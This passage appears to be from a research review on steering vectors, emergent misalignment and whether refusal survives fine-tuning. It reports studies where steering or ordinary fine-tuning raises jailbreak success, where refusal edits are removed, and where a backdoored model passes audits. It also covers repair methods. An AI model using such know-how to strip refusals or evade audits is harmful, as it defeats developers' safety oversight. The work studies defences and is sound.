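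Nadaf tested the idea in both spaces. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, the difference in activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. The main directions of this difference form a *persona subspace*, which exists before any harmful fine-tuning.

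| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Preventing weight updates along the subspace during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the restriction |
| Adding the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% without it |

Removing the persona subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model answered, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Three edits to the finished weights did not remove the misalignment either. One reason may be that later nonlinear layers can turn the effect of a weight change that writes in another direction into a shift along the persona subspace.

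Weight changes and activation steering seem to share a mechanism, since harmful fine-tuning works largely by shifting activations in a way that steering can imitate. But a direction found in the activations may not be the right one to edit in the weights. Nadaf's evidence comes from one model, and the weight-side runs trained fewer matrices than the activation-side runs. The removal that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have blocked that learning altogether rather than only its spread to other behavior.

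Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. For each version, they ranked attention heads by how far each moved activations toward misalignment, and three heads were in the top five every time. Restoring the original outputs of each version's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The final test had only nine questions, but the results suggest that fine-tuning on different narrow topics alters some of the same components.

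### How far the effects of steering spread

Cao and colleagues built their vectors from harmful data, but vectors meant to improve a model can also have side effects. *SteeringSafety*, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), is the broadest study of these effects. They used five methods to steer three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including social behavior, moral and political judgment, and reasoning.

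Their measure of spillover, which they call *entanglement*, is the square root of the average squared change on everything except the target:

entanglement = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

If four other scores change by 6, −8, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is 5. Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from canceling out, but it also makes an improvement count as much as a decline of the same size.

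Social behavior (such as sycophancy or needlessly prolonging a conversation) and moral and political judgment changed most, by more than 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 on the other models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points on every model, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all the spillover. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

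Some of the largest effects came from suppressing refusal, which no developer would do to make a model safer. Siu and colleagues left out steering toward refusal because it tends to make models refuse everything, although conditional activation steering and AlphaSteer largely avoid this problem. The most relevant case is therefore steering Llama against hallucinations that contradict the supplied text. Even when conditional, this steering made Llama comply with more harmful requests, express more explicit bias and do worse on moral questions.

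Conditional steering usually reduced entanglement for the same effect on the target behavior. It worked poorly against bias because the prompts about bias resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition for steering.

Jailbreaks make the safety problems caused by steering worse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering six models toward traits such as openness and self-awareness changed attack success rates by −50 to +57 points. A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect. For instance, steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made models more resistant to jailbreaks and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

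The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. Under one type of jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, though only 2% in the smallest. Removing the overlap in those five models reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%, so the overlap predicts the damage well but doesn't cause most of it. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal has several inputs. Later layers may also restore part of what the researchers removed.

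### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci argue that the safety cost lies in a component that one can separate from the useful part of the vector, but that this component is not the usual refusal direction. They search for a direction r of length 1 and subtract the part of the steering vector v that lies along it:

v* = v − (v·r)r

They then stretch v* back to the length of v. Suppose v is (3, −1), where the first entry produces the wanted trait and the second weakens refusal. With r = (0, 1), v* is (3, 0), which becomes (3.16, 0) after stretching. The trait gets slightly stronger, and the vector no longer weakens refusal.

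In a real model nobody knows r in advance, so the method finds it by *constrained optimization*, which means improving one quantity while keeping others within limits. The quantity to improve is the probability of words typical of refusals when the steered model reads harmful requests. There are two limits:

- On prompts about the trait, the model's predictions must stay close to those under the original vector.
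- On harmless prompts, refusal words must not become more likely than in the unsteered model.

Each limit has a penalty that grows while the current r violates it and shrinks once r satisfies it. The search therefore balances the three goals without anyone choosing fixed weights for them. It takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. (Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering.)

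They tested it on vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The first table shows attack success rates, averaged over the three traits, for plain requests and for six jailbreaks, three of which they had not used in the search.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
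| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The second shows how much of the steering effect remained after the correction, and how much the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts changed from the unsteered level, in percentage points.

| Model | Steering effect kept | Wrongful refusals, original vector | Wrongful refusals, corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
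| Qwen2.5-7B | 105% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 113% | −4.1 | −0.6 |

The limits were necessary. For one trait on Llama, removing the limit on wrongful refusals raised them by 13 points, and removing both limits raised them by 50 points.

These are good results, but "separable" may not be quite the right description. If the correction only removed a harmful part of the vector, attack success should return to the unsteered level, but on both Qwen models it fell below that. The search rewards any increase in refusal words on harmful requests, even beyond the original level, so it probably also turns the vector into a mild defense. The corrected vectors can't simply be pushing the model toward refusal, because on the Qwen models they also reduced attack success when Li and Kasneci subtracted them instead of adding them.

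The correction also has to be learned separately for each vector. The directions found for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three directions from a sycophancy vector, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. A correction learned for that vector lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Stronger steering can bring back some of the damage. At one and a half times the usual strength, the vector for the trait of accepting correction still raised attack success on Llama by up to 12.5 points after it was corrected, compared with up to 51.7 points for the original vector.

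### Steering itself or badly built vectors

Most of the increase in jailbreak success under steering seems to come from the particular vector used, rather than from the trait it produces. Two vectors can produce nearly the same trait with very different attack success rates, which would be impossible if the trait alone determined how much refusal weakened.

The side effects of the original vectors don't show that they were badly built. The vectors came from contrastive activation addition, the standard method, and all five methods in *SteeringSafety* had substantial side effects. Siu and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that these effects occur because features packed into the same dimensions interfere with each other. If so, a fixed vector added to every prompt will nearly always have some side effects, but a developer can still choose which ones to reduce. Li and Kasneci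 reduced the one they targeted. They did not test whether their corrected vectors still changed bias, moral judgment or political views, so the wider side effects that Siu and colleagues measured may remain.

### What is known about safety vectors

Nobody seems to have run a similarly broad test on safety vectors. The experiments described earlier mostly measured refusal, performance on the customer's task and sometimes general knowledge. A repaired model could pass all of those tests while becoming more sycophantic or biased. The medical model that became less safe after RESTA shows that a safety vector can fail at its intended purpose, but that result doesn't show how the vector affects other safety behavior.

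The closest evidence comes from training. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters to stop refusing in a single area, and they also refused less in other areas, such as bias. Adding a small amount of training data from the affected areas largely prevented this. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy also weakened refusal under pressure in Qwen3.5 models.

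A safety vector might have helpful side effects. Many safety vectors are the reverse of what a harmful copy learned. If that copy acquired a generally malicious persona, subtracting its task vector could push the model away from that persona on every subject. Nadaf's results are a reason for caution. When he added four task vectors from bad data on different subjects, the sum moved the model toward misaligned answers less than each of three of them did alone. The datasets in *SteeringSafety* work on any model, so testing an edited model would be straightforward.

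## Whether the effect survives further fine-tuning

However thoroughly a developer tests a model before release, the results apply only to the weights it tested. Companies often fine-tune released models on their own data, and each round changes the weights. A correction helps these companies only if it still works after fine-tuning or if somebody can easily restore it.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

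Further fine-tuning often weakens refusal even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They asked each model 330 harmful questions and counted the answers that received the worst harmfulness rating. The share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

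A newer experiment by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, needed far less data, with as few as 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success rates on Qi and colleagues' benchmark, with MMLU accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% (69%) | 75.4% (55%) | 2.4% (68%) | 71.2% (28%) | 44.8% (65%) |
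| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% (74%) | 63.6% (70%) | 4.5% (74%) | 57.9% (51%) | 9.1% (72%) |

The training was harsh, with five passes over the data and a learning rate 2.5 times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2. An MMLU score of 28% is close to guessing, so some of the Llama figures reflect general damage to the model. The Qwen result is more informative because, after training on 100 examples, that model lost most of its refusals but less than 5 points of MMLU accuracy. Extra safety training beforehand did not help. Guo and colleagues first trained both models until none of the attacks succeeded, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 86%.

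LoRA slows the loss of refusal but doesn't prevent it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics alone substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

To find out what had happened to refusal, Guo and colleagues applied Llama's final output step to the activations in every layer, which gives a rough idea of the word the model favors at that depth. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for complying words rose earlier and ended higher. So the model had not forgotten how to refuse. (They also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the difference. That is almost guaranteed, since only the output step comes after the final layer.)

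Refusal was easy to bring back, as expected if it is only outweighed. Training on 10 safety examples reduced the attack success rate to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reading, which wouldn't reveal refusals of harmless requests. Qi and colleagues had less success mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data, where even 1,000 of them lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Perhaps safety examples work better when used after the other fine-tuning, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

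### Fine-tuning a model that contains an edit

All of that concerns refusal that came from training. Glass and colleagues tested whether steering lasts any longer once someone has written it into the weights. They made two embedded edits to each of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened refusal by removing or reducing the refusal direction, and the other amplified a direction for brief answers. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways:

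- supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which they estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, using prompts from a public dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

Neither dataset was meant to undo the edits, but both pushed slightly against the one that weakened refusal.

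Glass and colleagues measure how much of an edit's effect on behavior remains by *preservation*:

P = (R_original − R_tuned) / (R_original − R_edited)

Here R is the refusal rate, or the response length for the brevity edit. P is 1 if the whole effect remains and 0 if the behavior has returned to its original level. Llama-3.2-3B refused 97% of harmful requests before the edit, 8% after it and 63% after supervised fine-tuning, so P is (97 − 63)/(97 − 8) = 0.38.

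| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | P | After reinforcement learning | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 8% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 3% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 10% | 0.89 |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 0.31 | 7% | 0.98 |

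A few hundred refusals among a quarter of a million training examples were apparently enough to restore most of the lost behavior. But P understates how much of the edit's effect survived in SOLAR. The same training raised an unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, so the edited model, at 62%, still refused noticeably less than it would have without the edit.

Glass and colleagues decline to compare the two runs because the data differed and the reinforcement learning took fewer steps at a tenth of the learning rate. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning is gentler in general. It may also have seemed gentler here because it can reward only what the model itself writes, and a model that hardly ever refuses produces few refusals to reward.

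The brevity edit lasted better on average. It had cut answers from 108 tokens to 61, and they were 69 tokens long after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, though, the three Llama models kept their short answers or shortened them further, while SOLAR's answers returned to their original length and Qwen's returned most of the way. Glass and colleagues think that an edit fades where the training data opposes it, and OpenOrca has little that directly rewards long answers. That is plausible, but they did not vary the share of opposing examples, and it doesn't explain why SOLAR lost the edit's effect completely.

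### How behavior returns around an intact edit

The obvious explanation for the returning refusals is that training had put the refusal direction back into the edited matrices. Glass and colleagues checked this with two measures. The *vector recovery ratio* compares how strongly a matrix writes along the edited direction d:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The *reversal fraction* measures how much of the edit E the training update U cancels:

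rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Both measures are 0 if the edit is untouched and 1 if training has reversed it completely.

They can disagree, because ρ looks only at size. Take the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and an edit that sets the first row to (0, 0):

| First row after fine-tuning | ρ | rev |
|---|---|---|
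| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0 |

In both cases the matrix writes along the first axis again, at a tenth of its original strength, but it responds to the same inputs as before only in the first case.

In the real models, ρ averaged 0.4% and never reached 2%. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09%, with a maximum of 0.79%. Across all 20 runs, ρ did not correlate significantly with how much of the original behavior had returned. The size of the fine-tuning update probably matters more than its direction, which Glass and colleagues emphasize. The update was nearly perpendicular to what the edit had removed (a cosine similarity of 0.071 for the edits that removed d completely). But when supervised fine-tuning followed the refusal edit, the part of the update along d was only about 2% as large as the original weights along d. Even if all of that part had pointed toward restoring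 those weights, it could hardly have undone an edit that removed most or all of them. Fine-tuning normally changes weights only slightly, so a large edit will nearly always look intact afterwards.

The refusals must therefore have returned some other way. The activation experiments suggested that several inputs can feed the decision to refuse. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two activation entries is above 2, and a harmful request sets them to 3 and 1. An edit that holds the first entry at zero lowers the sum to 1, and the model answers. If training on a few refusals then raises the second entry to 2.5, the model refuses again, although the first entry is still zero. Training could also change how later layers read the stream, and Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices that write to it. They did not trace how the refusals returned.

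Finding the edit still in the weights is no evidence that it still works. Glass and colleagues also suspect that the original direction no longer controls refusal once the behavior has returned. If so, steering along it again would do little. They did not test this, but it would matter to an operator who uses the direction for monitoring.

### From weakened refusal to strengthened refusal

The edit in these experiments made the models less safe, and fine-tuning partly restored their safety. A developer wants to know whether an edit that *strengthens* refusal survives fine-tuning, but that can only be inferred.

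The edited weights should persist here too, since that depends mostly on how little fine-tuning moves them. Whether the behavior persists is harder to predict. Glass and colleagues' account implies that a strengthened refusal should fade when the training data favors compliance, and ordinary instruction data consists almost entirely of helpful answers. None of those answers are to harmful requests, so they would weaken refusal only indirectly. But the same kind of data overwhelmed trained refusal in Guo and colleagues' experiments, and an edit that feeds the same late layers has no obvious protection. I would guess that such an edit lasts about as well as ordinary refusal training, surviving fairly well under a short LoRA run and badly under harsh training of all the weights.

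### Writing the original direction back in

If an edit fades, a developer can apply one after the fine-tuning instead. Besides adding a safety vector, one option is SPECTRA, the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It takes the refusal direction r from the aligned model that the customer started with and writes it into one layer of the customer's model:

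W′ = W + α·rrᵀΠW

The matrix Π is a projection like the one in LSSF, but it keeps the main directions of the fine-tuned model's outputs on harmful prompts. The method needs no gradient training and no safety data from the customer's field.

The edit is exactly equivalent to a form of steering whose strength depends on the input. Since h = Wx, the new output is

h′ = W′x = h + βr, with β = α·(r·Πh)

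Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8), Π keeps only the second entry, and α is 1. Π maps a harmless activation of (5, 0) to (0, 0), so β is 0 and the activation stays the same. For a harmful activation of (3, 2), Π gives (0, 2), so β is 1.6 and the activation becomes (3.96, 3.28).

This is more gradual than the switch in conditional activation steering because β varies smoothly. β can also be negative, which would push the model away from refusing. Π is also a loose filter. For the Llama 2 models, it kept between half and three quarters of all directions, so a lot of harmless activity must pass through it.

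In a preliminary test without Π, on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for medicine, adversarial suffixes succeeded 31% of the time. Writing a direction recomputed from the fine-tuned model into one layer reduced this to 25%, while writing the original model's direction into the same layer reduced it to 4%. The researchers traced the loss of refusal signal mainly to layers before the one they edited. SPECTRA therefore adds the signal back without reversing the changes that weakened it. Similarly, the models in the previous experiment regained refusal without reversing the edit.

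The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit for five publicly available fine-tuned models, and the change in wrongful refusals in percentage points.

| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Harmful requests in the model's own field | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
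| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

The gains are large for Gemma 2 and uneven for Llama 2. On the Llama finance model, two of the other attacks worked exactly as often as before. Where the suffix results are good, they are fairly strong evidence, because the researchers also optimized suffixes against the edited models.

The models mostly kept their utility. Scores on medical questions did not change, and scores in law and finance rose or fell by 1 to 3 points. The largest loss was in the Gemma finance model, which fell from 91% to 86% on a reading test.

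The researchers did not fine-tune any of the repaired models again. Their test for wrongful refusals was easy because it used 1,000 everyday Alpaca instructions rather than harmless prompts that look alarming. Their comparison with rival methods is also doubtful. Conditional activation steering reportedly raised wrongful refusals by 62 points on average, but in its creators' tests it refused only 2% to 6% of ordinary instructions, so the comparison probably used poor settings for it.

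### A safety check beside the model

A developer who runs the model can add a safeguard without changing its weights. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network that reads the fine-tuned model's activations and scores each prompt from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise, the model's answer is unchanged. This is not steering, because the network only reads the activations, much like the monitoring described earlier.

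Training a new side network for every customer would be slow, so a second network, called a *hypernetwork*, produces its weights:

1. Run 50 prompts from the customer's task through the fine-tuned model, and average the activations in each layer.
2. Feed these averages to the hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of the side network in one pass.
3. Attach the side network, which adds 3% to 4% to the number of parameters.

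The procedure takes less than a minute on one GPU. Most of the computation comes earlier, when the developer must fine-tune the base model on many datasets, train a side network for each version, and train the hypernetwork to reproduce them.

Aliev and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with 22 datasets, always testing on datasets the hypernetwork had not seen. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The side network brought the rate below 1% for every fine-tuned version. Average accuracy on the customers' tasks fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen, although two of the twelve Llama versions lost about 3.5 points.

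These harmful rates are very low, but the test was fairly easy. The harmful prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, and the harmless ones came from the customers' tasks, such as science quizzes and news classification. A classifier can tell a quiz question from a request for help with a crime without being good at borderline cases. Aliev and colleagues did not test separately for over-refusal.

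It is also unclear how much the side network needs to be tailored to each model. A side network generated for a LoRA version worked just as well on a version with all its weights fine-tuned on the same data, reducing harmful answers from 14.6% to 0.1%. This is encouraging for durability, since the side network evidently still works after some change in the model's weights. But the result also raises the possibility that a single shared side network would work nearly as well, and the experiments don't rule this out.

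### Steering during the fine-tuning

*Preventative steering* tries to prevent the damage. It comes from 2025 work on *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The developer adds the vector for an *unwanted* trait during training and removes it afterwards.

Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning reduces how much the weights must change to match the training data. Suppose the data shows the trait at strength 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training would change the weights until the model produces 5. If the vector already supplies 4, training only has to change the weights enough to add 1, so the trait remains at strength 1 once the vector is removed.

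Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this "explaining away" and give a more general argument. The best policy π* under a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀, satisfies

log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/β + constant

If the reward partly favors an unwanted trait, training normally strengthens that trait in the model. Steering toward the trait during training raises log π₀ for answers that show it, so the weights need to change less. Explicitly prompting for the trait during training should work the same way, as should subtracting the trait's score from the reward. In tests with five traits planted in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, all three approaches substantially reduced the traits. Bhalla and colleagues add that steering *against* a wanted trait should make the model learn it more strongly, which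 resembles the training for redundant refusal described earlier.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the method with steering at run time. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level, but at different costs:

| Version | New facts answered correctly |
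|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering at run time | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering also left MMLU accuracy intact, while run-time steering reduced it considerably. During fine-tuning on medical data that did not encourage any bad trait, preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their original levels and barely changed MMLU accuracy.

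None of this says whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured that on three models, training them on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy. The hallucination data badly damaged refusal by itself, and preventative steering prevented much of the damage:

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
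|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Oddly, the vector protected refusal much better than it prevented hallucination, possibly because training a model to hallucinate also makes it more likely to answer any request. Hallucination may have persisted because Tang and colleagues steered in only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered in all of them. Tang and colleagues also didn't test harmless prompts, so some of the improvement in refusal could be over-refusal.

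With the sycophancy data, the changes were smaller and the benchmark results were mixed. On the larger Qwen model, one measure of attack success did not change, another fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run. MMLU varied by about 2 points or less as the steering strength changed, on every model and with both kinds of data, so checking MMLU alone would not have revealed any of these shifts.

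Neither Chen and Arditi nor Tang and colleagues used a vector for refusal or compliance itself. Using one would be the natural test for a company that wants to fine-tune on ordinary data without losing refusals.

### Who controls the model afterwards

Which option is best depends largely on who trains and runs the model after the developer has finished with it.

| Option | Needed while the model runs | Included in a copy of the weights | After another round of fine-tuning |
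|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time steering | Steering code | No | Recompute or re-test the direction |
| HyperSafe | Side network and routing code | No | Generate a new side network |
| SPECTRA | Nothing | Yes | Apply again, with new settings |
| Preventative steering | Nothing | Yes | Has to be part of that training |
| A few safety examples | Nothing | Yes | Train on them again |

A provider that hosts both the fine-tuning and the finished model can steer the model during the customer's training, add safety examples at the end of that training, test the result, and keep a check such as HyperSafe outside the weights that the customer's data can change. Qi and colleagues recommend auditing every fine-tuned model before release, though they also show that a model trained with a hidden trigger can pass such an audit.

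Glass and colleagues advise providers in this position to steer at run time instead of embedding the edit, because they can recompute the vector after each round of training. In the SPECTRA results, however, the recomputed vector worked much worse than the original on the medical model. A provider should try both vectors and search again for the best layer, which changed in four of the five models.

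Once the weights are public, only the last three options reach the people who download the model, and whether the changes keep working depends on whoever fine-tunes it next. A company can test its own version and repair it with SPECTRA or a handful of safety examples, since the aligned original is also public. If it never tests for refusal, it won't notice the loss, because the model may still do its job well. Someone who wants the refusals gone can also train them away, and none of these methods is claimed to prevent that.
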